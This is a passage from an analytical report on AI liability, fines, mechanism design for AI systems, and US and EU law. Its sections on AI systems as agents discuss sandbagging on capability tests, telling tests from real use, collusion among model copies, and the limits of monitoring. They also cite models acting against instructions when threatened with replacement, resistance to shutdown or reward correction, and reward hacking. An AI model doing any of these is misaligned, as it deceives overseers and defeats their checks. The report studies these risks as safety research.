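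The fee also has to respond to hidden effort. In the running example, a developer takes the precautions only if they lower the experts' estimate of its expected harm by at least 10. If the experts can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the fee is just a tax on training large models. It may discourage some dangerous training runs, but it won't make developers more careful in the runs they do.

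Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favours projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give 1 each, the project receives 16, including 12 from the state, whereas the state adds nothing if one developer gives 4. The scheme encourages developers to fund research that benefits all of them, but a developer that can pose as four contributors can also draw the 12 from the state.

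### Lenders and clients

A law can also extend liability to those who finance or hire a risky firm. Shavell concludes that this works much like compulsory insurance. A lender will insist on precautions if it can observe them, but otherwise it will charge more interest, which reduces the firm's care as in the taxi example.

A liable lender may also require the owners to put more of their own money into the firm, which makes them more careful. Because these effects work against each other, making the lender pay for only part of the harm is generally best when it can't observe care. Shavell writes that Boyer and Laffont's 1997 study of bank liability for environmental damage reaches similar conclusions. He also cites work showing that liable parties may reduce their own capital to limit their exposure, even though this hurts their business somewhat. Hiriart and Martimort's *The Benefits of Extended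 Liability* considers the buyers of a risky firm's goods, who can influence the firm through the contracts they offer it.

Suppose a large company, the client, hires a small developer, and the regulator has to decide which one to fine. An older result, the equivalence principle, holds that the choice makes no difference, because the two can shift the cost between themselves by changing the price. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) shows that this result depends on the client having a duty to make sure the developer can pay. Without that duty, the client gains when the developer can't pay, because the two together then owe less. In Pommey's main case, where the client has most of the bargaining power, the regulator gets the most care by fining only the client.

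The client still has to motivate the developer. If it can observe the precautions, it can pay 10 for them and save 30 in expected fines. If it can't, it has to promise a developer with 200 the bonus of about 133 calculated earlier, which costs far more than 30, so it prefers to bear the risk. In Pommey's model, a client always buys some care, because the first units of effort cost almost nothing. But the running example has a single expensive precaution, so extended liability changes the developer's behaviour only if the harm is larger. If the harm were 10,000 with the same probabilities, the precautions would save the client 300 and it would pay the bonus.

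### When several parties can prevent the harm

The supplier of an AI model and the company that uses it can often both reduce the risk. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team can't give all its members efficient incentives if it has to divide exactly what it produces among them. A member works efficiently only if it receives all of each extra dollar its effort creates, and two members can't both receive all of the same dollar.

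The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose the supplier and the user can each take a precaution that costs 10 and lowers expected harm by 15. If they split liability equally, a precaution saves the firm taking it only 7.5, so neither firm takes one. For both to take precautions, each would have to bear at least two thirds of the harm, so together they would pay at least 1,333 for a harm of 1,000. If each paid the full 1,000, both would have the right incentive whatever their precautions cost.

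The extra money has to go to someone outside the team, such as a public fund, because victims who received it would have a reason to exaggerate harm or even welcome it. The two firms have a strong reason to conceal harm together, since they would otherwise pay more than the harm is worth. Each firm also needs enough assets to pay. Alternatively, if the firms can verify each other's precautions by inspection, they can require those precautions by contract and share ordinary damages.

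Pommey finds that if partners have limited assets and the regulator fines one more heavily, they will agree to leave their money with the other when an accident happens. The regulator gets the most care by dividing the fine about equally, with somewhat more for the partner likely to have more assets. Pommey assumes that the regulator wants only to minimise accidents, so the result doesn't account for the cost of precautions.

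### AI providers and the firms that build on them

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. The analysis starts with the case where only the firms pay for accidents.

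Each firm's costs include a term for accidents,

b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own safety investment and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general-purpose training is less useful for the firm's particular task. The constant b measures how much accidents cost when safety is poor, and β how quickly training reduces them.

A firm that invests at all invests just enough to bring the total, k + n^ρ, up to its target. If the target is 100 and the provider's contribution rises from 40 to 60, the firm cuts its own from 60 to 40. A law that makes the provider contribute more therefore saves the firms money but doesn't make the system safer unless the provider's contribution exceeds the target.

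The provider has an incentive to invest even when it pays none of the cost of accidents, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share the gain with them. Suppose an investment by the provider saves ten firms 1 each in safety training, and the provider has enough bargaining power to capture half of that saving through a subscription fee. The provider will then spend at most 5 on an investment worth 10. Charging per token weakens its incentive further. The firms, by contrast, invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others.

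#### When moving liability changes nothing

Tsoy then makes the provider liable. If the law only transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, fees rise enough to compensate the provider. A firm that expected to pay 30 for accidents might now pay 20 for accidents and 10 more in fees. Investments and profits stay the same.

Adding new liability can change investment in either direction. Safety investment depends on the product

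(1 − a − w) × b,

where a is the part of a firm's costs that safety training can't reduce and w is the provider's cost of running the model for each unit the firm sells. Suppose the bracket is 0.50 and b is 0.02. If the new liability is for accidents that training can prevent, it might raise b to 0.03 and lower the bracket only to 0.49. The product then rises by 47%, and the firms' target with it. If the new liability is mostly for accidents that no training can prevent, it might raise b to 0.0204 and lower the bracket to 0.45. The product then falls by 8%, because the firms sell less and have less reason to invest.

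The result that a transfer of liability changes nothing depends on two assumptions that often fail in the problems considered here. The first is that everyone can pay for accidents. If the firms had few assets, moving liability to a rich provider would increase the total the two sides expected to pay, which in effect adds liability. The second is that a liable provider can hold each firm to a promised level of safety investment, since in Tsoy's model they bargain over that investment as well as the fee. If the investment is hidden, a firm that has passed its liability to the provider can cut its precautions, and the provider pays for the resulting accidents.

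Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. The model gives a regulator reason to worry less about which company is formally liable for these errors, if both companies are solvent and can check each other's work. But it matters a great deal which company has to pay for a rare harm that could bankrupt one of them.

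## When the agent is the AI system itself

So far the agent has been a company that builds or sells an AI system. Some researchers instead treat the system itself as the agent. The principal is then the person or company that trains or uses the system, whom they call the designer. The system may pursue an objective the designer didn't intend, and the designer can't see everything the system can do or what it does on a job.

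A developer that becomes a principal in this sense is still the public's agent. If it would bear little of the harm, it has little reason to design the system's rewards to prevent that harm. Incentives for AI systems therefore supplement the contracts with developers discussed above but can't replace them.

### What replaces payment

Most AI systems have no money to gain or lose, but the designer has other tools. These differ in cost and in whether the designer can use them to respond to harm that is revealed late.

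| Instrument | Cost to the designer | Upper limit | Response to harm found after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Almost none | None | Only by retraining the system |
| Permissions, such as access to a bank account | The work the system could have done | Removing all access | Possible while the system is in use |
| Continued deployment | The whole service | Shutdown | Possible while the system is in use |

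A training reward is a number that makes some behaviour more likely, so the designer can set it as high as they like. In the running example, a developer with no assets needed a bonus of 333, of which 317 was rent. If the agent is an AI system in training, nobody has to pay that rent. Suppose skipping the precautions is worth as much to the system as a reward of 10, and the designer can simulate the job with the true rates of harm, 5% without precautions and 2% with them. Any penalty above 333 for each simulated harm then makes the system take the precautions.

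But the simulation has to include the harm. If the harm appears only in the real world, five years after release, the training that shaped the system's choice will have ended long before. Retraining can improve what the system does next, but the prospect of retraining deters carelessness only if the system anticipates it and acts to avoid it. The threat of losing future access has a similar limitation, because a model that its developer replaces after one year has no access left to lose in year five.

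*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns against deliberately giving AI systems more to lose. It argues that a system that values its own financial resources could come into conflict with the people it works for. One that values its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it from causing harm.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

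*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers a general model of incentives for AI systems. A system's type consists of its preferences and its capabilities, which include the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. The designer knows neither the preferences nor the capabilities. The designer commits to a rule, the system makes a report, and the rule recommends a course of action and sets the rewards. The system then learns more about the situation and acts.

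A "report" here can be a test score, an answer in an interview or a record from a trial period. A company that grants permissions according to test results therefore offers a menu, and a strategic system could choose from it by adjusting its scores.

An AI system can understate its capabilities by failing tests on purpose, but it can't overstate them, because it can't pass tests that are beyond its abilities. In the model, a system can claim to be of a given type only if it could pass every test that a system of that type could pass.

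The rule must make it worthwhile for the system both to report honestly and to act as recommended. Deterring each kind of misconduct separately isn't enough, because a system could pretend to be weak, receive the light supervision meant for weak systems, and then use the capability it had hidden. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the designer can achieve an outcome with a more complicated rule, they can also achieve it with one that makes honesty and obedience the system's best choice.

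This analysis applies even if the system doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, the surviving misconduct will be the kind they don't detect. This is a particular problem when harm appears late. Retraining once a year on all the harm found so far will soon discourage shortcuts whose harm appears within months, but those whose harm takes five years to appear will survive at least that long.

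### Underperforming on tests

A system is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. Bergemann and colleagues work out when a designer can prevent this. Suppose a system buys supplies for a hospital, and the right amount to spend, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system will know the right amount, but it prefers to spend b more, where b is its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

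The designer can't check each purchase but can set a spending limit. If the system's bias b is known, the best limit is 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3 and no limit, the average loss is 0.090, which is worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the system and always spending 0.5. A limit of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054.

Now suppose systems also differ in capability, meaning the largest purchase a system can carry out. The designer tests capability and sets the limit based on the score. The table shows the limits the designer would choose if it knew each system's capability and bias, both when more capable systems are more biased and when they are less biased.

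| Capability | Bias, if it rises with capability | Best limit | Bias, if it falls with capability | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias falls with capability, a higher score brings a looser limit, so no system gains by failing the test. A weaker, more biased system would benefit from the looser limit but can't reach the required score. The designer therefore does as well as it would with full knowledge.

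If bias rises with capability, the most capable system gets a limit of 0.70 by doing its best and 0.78 by scoring 0.8, so it will underperform on the test. To prevent this, the designer must never tighten the limit as scores rise. The best such rule sets one limit for all systems, which is about 0.75 if capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The test is then useless, because the designer would set the same limit without it.

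When testing is futile, the designer doesn't always lose much by not knowing each system's bias. Suppose all systems are fully capable, half have no bias and half have a bias of 0.3. The best rule is again a single limit, about 0.79, and the average loss is 0.030. A designer that knew each system's bias would still lose 0.027 on average, only 0.003 less.

These results assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability and that two equally capable systems are equally biased. The model can't establish whether more capable systems are better aligned, so a developer that uses capability tests to set permissions needs separate evidence about this.

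### Rewards without a limit

Cremer and McLean's bets on a rival's report can require a company to stake more than it could pay. Bergemann and colleagues show that this problem doesn't arise when the stakes are training rewards.

Their scheme needs at least two systems. Each reports its type and receives a score for how well the beliefs that go with that type predict the other systems' reports. A further part of the reward cancels the system's own preferences among the actions the designer wants, and any other action brings an unlimited penalty. A system that lies about its type expects to lose

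Λ × (squared distance between its true beliefs and those of the type it claims),

where Λ is a scale that the designer chooses. Suppose one type puts a 60% chance on its neighbour reporting "safe" and another type puts it at 40%. The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, so Λ has to be 12.5 times the most that a lie could otherwise gain. If the chances are 51% and 49%, Λ has to be 1,250 times that gain. A hundredfold increase in stakes could make a bet impossible for a company, but here the designer only has to change one number. With a large enough Λ, it can implement any plan that the systems are able to carry out.

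The result holds only if every type has different beliefs about the others, as with Cremer and McLean's bets, and the designer knows what each type believes. Each system must also expect the others to be honest. Honesty is one equilibrium, but Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work, and copies of the same model might easily coordinate on a lie. If types vary continuously, there may be no finite scale that deters very small lies, for the reason given earlier.

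The scheme also needs an evaluator that can tell whether a system has departed from the plan, because rewards in the model can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. The designer achieves the first best if the evaluator can measure both the action and the situation exactly, but rewards are useless if it can measure neither. Unlimited rewards therefore solve the problem of unknown preferences but not that of unobservable precautions.

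The model also assumes that the system adds the reward to its own payoff, as though both were in the same units. It would take experiments to show whether multiplying a reward by a thousand affects a real system the way the model assumes.

### Using one system to check another

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a scheme that works without anyone learning the right answer, which would help when results come late. Suppose the hospital uses two purchasing systems that make separate purchases, and the right amount is the same for both. The designer knows that the systems' biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. The designer imposes a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two amounts. If the biases are +0.3 and −0.3, one system spends 0.03 too much and the other 0.03 too little, instead of 0.3. A larger penalty would bring both closer to the right amount.

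The scheme depends on knowing how the biases are related. Two systems that are both biased toward overspending by 0.3 already agree, so the scheme does not penalize them and they keep overspending. Systems trained on similar data may well share biases.

The designer could also let a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Suppose the supervisor can detect the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but itself prefers to spend 0.1 too much. The table shows the designer's average loss.

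| What the supervisor controls | Stronger system has a bias of 0.3 | Stronger system is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | 0.090 | 0 |
| Permissions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A supervisor with more control can correct a badly biased system, but it can also impose its own bias on a good one. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by having the designer give the supervisor a menu of reward schedules, each matched to a level of bias in the stronger system. If the supervisor picks the wrong schedule, the stronger system sometimes takes an extreme action that the supervisor dislikes. The supervisor therefore picks the right one, and the loss falls to zero.

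This works only if the supervisor measures the bias exactly. If it underestimates the bias by 0.05 by mistake, the stronger system takes the extreme action 5% of the time. In this example, that means spending over $1.5 million when the right amount is never more than $1 million. A safety regulator would have good reason to reject a scheme in which small errors can lead to such large ones.

### Tests that might be real

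Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a designer who can neither punish the AI system nor restrict its options. The designer can still simulate the task and keep the system from knowing whether it is facing a test or the real task. This requires preventing the system from remembering where it is in the sequence of tasks, which is the "imperfect recall" of the title.

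A misaligned system that cannot tell tests from the real task may pursue its own objective in a test, which lets the designer screen it out before deployment. If the system instead behaves well because any task might be a test, it also behaves well on the real task, so the tests discipline it. Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests, the designer can screen or discipline the system as thoroughly as they like.

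The designer does best if it can commit to a testing rule in advance. Screening still works without that commitment, but testing then helps only if the system has imperfect recall. Screening also works if the system sees clues that partly reveal whether the task is real. This matters in practice because Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance.

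Tests avoid the revelation lag only for misconduct that an evaluator can recognise during the test. If a shortcut looks harmless in the test but causes damage five years later, repeating the test won't expose it.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer can limit an AI system's information and discretion so that even a system with harmful goals can do only limited harm. This approach complements efforts to detect misaligned systems.

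### Widening permissions in stages

Bergemann and colleagues' model covers a single round of reporting and acting. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends the analysis over time, so that the permissions a system can expect later affect what it reports and does now. The framework separates what a system can do from what the designer authorises it to do. It also allows for rewards that take resources to provide, such as computing power.

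In Tian's example of staged autonomy, the designer decides in each period how much control to give a system. Only the system knows η, the value it places on a unit of control. A fraction ρ of this value carries over from one period to the next, and a random shock changes the rest. As with the menu of liability shares, giving more control to one type increases the rent of better types. If the starting value η₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the designer responds by acting as if the value in period t were only

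η_t − (1 − η₁) × ρ^(t−1).

The deduction shrinks over time because what the system knew at the start becomes a weaker predictor of its present value. For a system whose value stays at 0.6, with ρ at 0.8 and one choice of the other parameters, the designer grants the following shares of the control it would grant with full information.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full control | 50% | 60% | 68% | 80% | 93% |

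Control widens here regardless of the safety record. It starts small to limit the agent's rent, and that reason disappears if the designer loses nothing by giving rewards, as Bergemann and colleagues assume. A regulator that widens permissions after years without harm is instead responding to the system's record.

The system in the example also chooses privately how intensively to use its control. This hidden action adds a separate restriction, because the designer can influence it only through rewards tied to observable outcomes. If those rewards can't be strong enough, the designer must accept a less desirable level of use, even from the best type. Tian finds that the overall distortion then doesn't necessarily shrink steadily over time.

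Better monitoring can't hurt a designer who is free to ignore the findings. But acting on every finding can leave the designer worse off, because findings affect the AI system's later permissions and so change what it gains by misbehaving now. The designer may do better to use or disclose only some of them.

### Objections to the analogy

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI systems are comparable to human agents whenever they have private information and goals that conflict with their principal's. An AI system that receives part of a job has seen material that its supervisor hasn't, its parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanation of a decision may differ from the reasoning that produced it. As evidence of conflicting goals, the paper cites simulations in which models acted against their instructions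 when threatened with replacement.

#### Stable preferences

An incentive works only if the agent responds to it consistently, and it isn't obvious that AI systems do. Bergemann and colleagues reply that "preferences" can be shorthand for coherent choices. They cite one study in which GPT models' choices often passed economists' standard tests of consistency, and another in which larger models chose more consistently. They also expect commercial pressure to favour coherent systems.

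They acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. This is a serious restriction for a safety contract because a deployed system receives many different prompts, some from people trying to misuse it, and a reward that works under one prompt may fail under another.

The system may also change after it receives the job. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists this among the differences from human delegation and proposes, as a safeguard, a mandate that records the system's purpose and authority and continues to apply as the system adapts. Under this mandate, the system can give other systems no more authority than it has itself. This limits the damage a changed system can do, but it doesn't restore an incentive designed for the original one.

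#### Actions nobody foresaw

Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many fears about advanced AI concern actions that no human has thought of, so a model that leaves them out can't show that they are unlikely. Adding such actions may not help much either, because the result follows directly from the modeller's assumptions about what the agent can do and what the principal overlooks.

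Agency theory has been useful to human employers even though they also fail to foresee what their employees will do. It is unclear whether the gap in foresight is much larger with AI. Bergemann and colleagues partly address this gap, since their designer doesn't know which actions a given system can carry out. But the designer does know the full list of possible actions. A designer could forbid everything it hasn't expressly allowed, but an allowed action may still have unexpected effects.

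*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a person who must decide whether to delegate to an AI system before knowing which problems will arise. Delegation can be rational if the system does well enough on the likely problems. But a capable system will face different problems than its user would have, because it has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. The user must therefore compare two sets of problems, one of which may be largely unfamiliar.

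#### Principals weaker than their agents

Principal-agent models also rarely consider an agent more capable than the principal, and they usually assume that enforcement works. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a forbidden action carries an infinite penalty, so no system takes it. Limits on real systems can fail, as they did in the Anthropic and Google incidents of 2026.

When violations come to light quickly, people would plausibly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce limits on them. With a lag of several years, though, people may come to depend on a system before they learn that the limits have failed.

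### Alignment as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a training reward to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, can't describe or prove some of what matters, or find it too expensive to try. Rewards for AI systems have gaps for the same reasons. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to collect points by circling some of the targets without finishing the race.

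On this view, a flawed reward is normal, and designers should plan for it. One remedy resembles selling the project to the agent. For a system that tags photographs for a social network, the reward could depend partly on the company's wider results, such as advertising revenue or bad publicity. Those results would reflect some offensive mistakes that the narrow reward misses, but they still arrive late and leave out harm that doesn't hurt the company.

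A designer can also plan to correct the reward after learning more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently strategic system might resist the change or withhold information to influence it. In a human contract, the principal would need the agent's consent to new terms, and the original terms would determine how much the principal had to offer to get it. The designer should therefore choose the initial reward with later corrections in mind.

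Their main proposal concerns what fills the gaps in a contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to dismissal, guilt, a bad reputation or having to pay damages. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Courts and social norms add implied terms to the human contract, and the worker can anticipate those terms before any court has ruled.

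Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can draw on such outside norms in a similar way. They don't think designers can just write the norms into the system, because the right answer varies too much from case to case. For example, the worker should probably break the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients.

Predicting how people will eventually judge a shortcut would help with late harm, because the system wouldn't have to wait for the harm to appear. But the worker avoids breaking the vase partly because she would be worse off if she did. A system that correctly predicts that people will disapprove in year five would also need a reason to act on that prediction today.

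## How present law and commercial contracts compare

A fine gives an AI developer a reason to take a hidden precaution only if

F × Δq × e^(−rt) ≥ c.

F is the largest possible fine, Δq is how much skimping raises the chance of paying it, t is the number of years until payment, r is the developer's discount rate, and c is the cost of the precaution. If the law bars fines after T years and t exceeds T, the left side is zero no matter how large F is. In the running example, c is 10 million, and the calculations below treat one euro as equal to one dollar.

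### Fines in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. California's act of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If one of these developers doesn't follow its framework, publishes misleading statements about it or fails to report a serious incident, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

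A $1 million fine can't motivate a precaution that costs $10 million, even if detection is certain. To obtain $10 million in fines, the attorney general would have to prove ten separate violations, and the act doesn't define how to count them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the maximum fines for four violations would equal the precaution's cost if all four were certain to be caught. Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

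Legislators considered larger fines. New York cut its limits from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California cut its limit from $10 million to $1 million while its bill was in progress, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original fine for a repeat violation would have been enough to deter skimping in the running example if skimping raised the chance of paying it by a third.

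In California and New York, these penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties, such as reporting incidents, but faces no fine under these provisions if it ignores them. Smaller companies are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, so liability for harm is a weak substitute for fines.

#### What triggers a fine

All of these fines depend on what the developer did, not on whether anyone was hurt, so they can be imposed before harm appears, and a careful developer isn't fined for harm caused by bad luck. But the developer writes its own framework. If it expects a precaution to become expensive, it can leave it out, or remove it later and publish a justification within 30 days. Raising the fine for broken promises would give developers more reason to make vague ones.

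The reporting duties cover few near misses. A "critical safety incident" in California and New York means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters or alters them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
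- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare intrusion described earlier injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the model had deceived OpenAI in this way. The running example's harm of exactly $1 billion would fall just short of the second category if it were all property damage.

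California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither deadline starts while a developer has no idea that anything went wrong, so a developer that never searches its logs has little risk of violating them.

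#### Who might notice

Staff can see safety effort that outsiders can't. California bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek the act's fines. According to the committee analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which excludes some people who may know that a test never took place.

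Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must assess compliance with the framework and the quality of internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe.

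Even if the audit finds 90% of skipped precautions, the expected fine for a first violation rises to only 0.9, so better detection doesn't solve the problem when the fine is this small. The bill also requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. Losing customers after a bad audit could easily cost the developer more than the fine.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

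The EU's AI Act has much higher limits for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The table shows how much skimping on precautions that cost 10 would have to raise the chance of a maximum fine for those precautions to be worthwhile.

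| Rule | Largest total fine | Increase needed if the developer pays at once | Increase needed if it pays in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| New York or Illinois, four violations | 10 | 100 points | impossible |
| AI Act, turnover of 500 or less | 15 | 67 points | impossible |
| AI Act, turnover of 2,000 | 60 | 17 points | 35 points |
| AI Act, turnover of 20,000 | 600 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |

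The fine could deter the largest developer in the table from skimping even if the Commission learned of it only through harm. A careful developer owes nothing, as under a negligence rule, so skimping raises the chance of a fine by the full five percentage points, more than the 3.5 needed with a five-year lag. If every breach revealed by harm led to a maximum fine in year five, a turnover of about 14,000 would be enough.

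The Commission may rarely impose the maximum, because it has to consider proportionality and how serious and long-lasting the breach was. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer with a turnover of 20,000 would need the same increase in detection as one with a turnover of 2,000 facing the maximum. Some precautions also cost far more than 10. If safety testing means a six-month delay that costs the developer 1,000, a fine of 600 can't motivate the testing even if detection is certain.

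The limit on the fine depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year". If that means the year before the fining decision, as seems likely, the limit rises as the developer grows while an infringement stays hidden. A developer whose turnover rises from 2,000 to 20,000 could then be fined 600 for a choice it made when the maximum was 60. If the developer's business has collapsed by the time of the fining decision, the limit falls.

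#### Access and orders to withhold a model

Regulators may be able to detect inadequate safety effort before it leads to harm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will evaluate models and run proceedings. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and parameters, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what evaluators did, which should make it harder for the developer to prepare a model for the evaluators' tests.

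In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. A ban could be a larger threat than the fine. Suppose the developer with a turnover of 20,000 earns a quarter of it in the EU. Two months off the market would cost it about 833 in revenue, although the loss of profit would be smaller. Such an order can also force the six-month delay that a fine of 600 couldn't motivate.

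These powers are too new to estimate how often the Commission will detect an infringement or how much it will fine providers. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

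### Liability for defective software

Unlike most fines, compensation grows with the harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

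The directive sets no upper limit on damages and forbids both contracts and national laws from limiting what an injured person can claim. But it covers only some harms and some victims:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Losses of companies and public bodies |
| Damage to private property | Damage to property used only for work |
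| Loss of personal data files | Loss of data used for work |
| Software supplied commercially, even free of charge | Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity |

If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital gets nothing under the directive, but a patient injured as a result can sue. In the running example, developers with enough assets take the precautions if they expect to pay for at least a third of the harm, or 71% with a five-year lag. When most of the harm falls on businesses, the directive alone will not make developers expect to pay that much.

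A proposed companion law would have dealt with carelessness in AI more generally, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Businesses therefore depend on each country's ordinary liability law and on their contracts.

#### Proving the defect

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An outsider would find it hard to prove this about an AI model, so the directive shifts part of the burden of proof. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously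 malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect or causal link, the court must presume the defect or link when it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A presumption based on safety rules can restore the incentive to take precautions when incomplete coverage weakens it. Suppose the directive covers half of the harm, and victims win half their cases whether or not the developer took the precautions. A careless developer then expects to pay 12.5 and a careful one 5. The precautions save 7.5, which is less than they cost, so the developer skips them. Suppose instead that the precautions are mandatory, and victims win 80% of cases against developers that skipped them and 30% of cases against those that took them. The careless developer then expects to pay 20 and the careful one 3. The precautions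 save 17, which is more than they cost, so the developer takes them. If payment comes only in year five, the saving shrinks to about 8, which is too little to cover their cost, and the developer skips them.

#### Flaws that nobody could have found

A developer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is what was knowable, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence, though they must justify any new measure and limit it to particular kinds of products.

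The defence could discourage research into new safety tests. A developer that invents and publishes a test for a hidden flaw makes the flaw discoverable, which weakens its own defence in later cases. Publication would also weaken its rivals' defences, which might make the developer less reluctant to publish.

Software makers also have duties after release. A developer usually can't escape liability for a defect by showing that it appeared after release if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within the developer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. For an AI service on the developer's own servers, the law can therefore reward care long after release, which shortens the lag between the last chance to take care and the harm. It is less clear how much this helps once people have downloaded and changed a model. A company that substantially modifies a product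 outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer itself.

### Cut-off dates

The directive gives victims three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The three years therefore don't run while the developer conceals these facts. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantially modified version gets its own ten-year period.

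The European Commission normally has five years from an infringement to fine the provider of a general-purpose model. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. An investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, but the Commission must impose the fine within ten years, not counting time when a court is reviewing its decision.

Suppose a developer skips a required test and releases a model in January 2027, and the skipped test counts as a single infringement that ended that month.

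| What happens | Can the Commission still fine the developer? | Can an injured person still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in January 2030, obvious at once | Yes, until January 2032 or longer if it investigates | Until January 2033 |
| Injury in January 2034, obvious at once | Only if it was already investigating | Until January 2037 |
| Injury in 2029, first noticeable in January 2040 | No | Until January 2043 |
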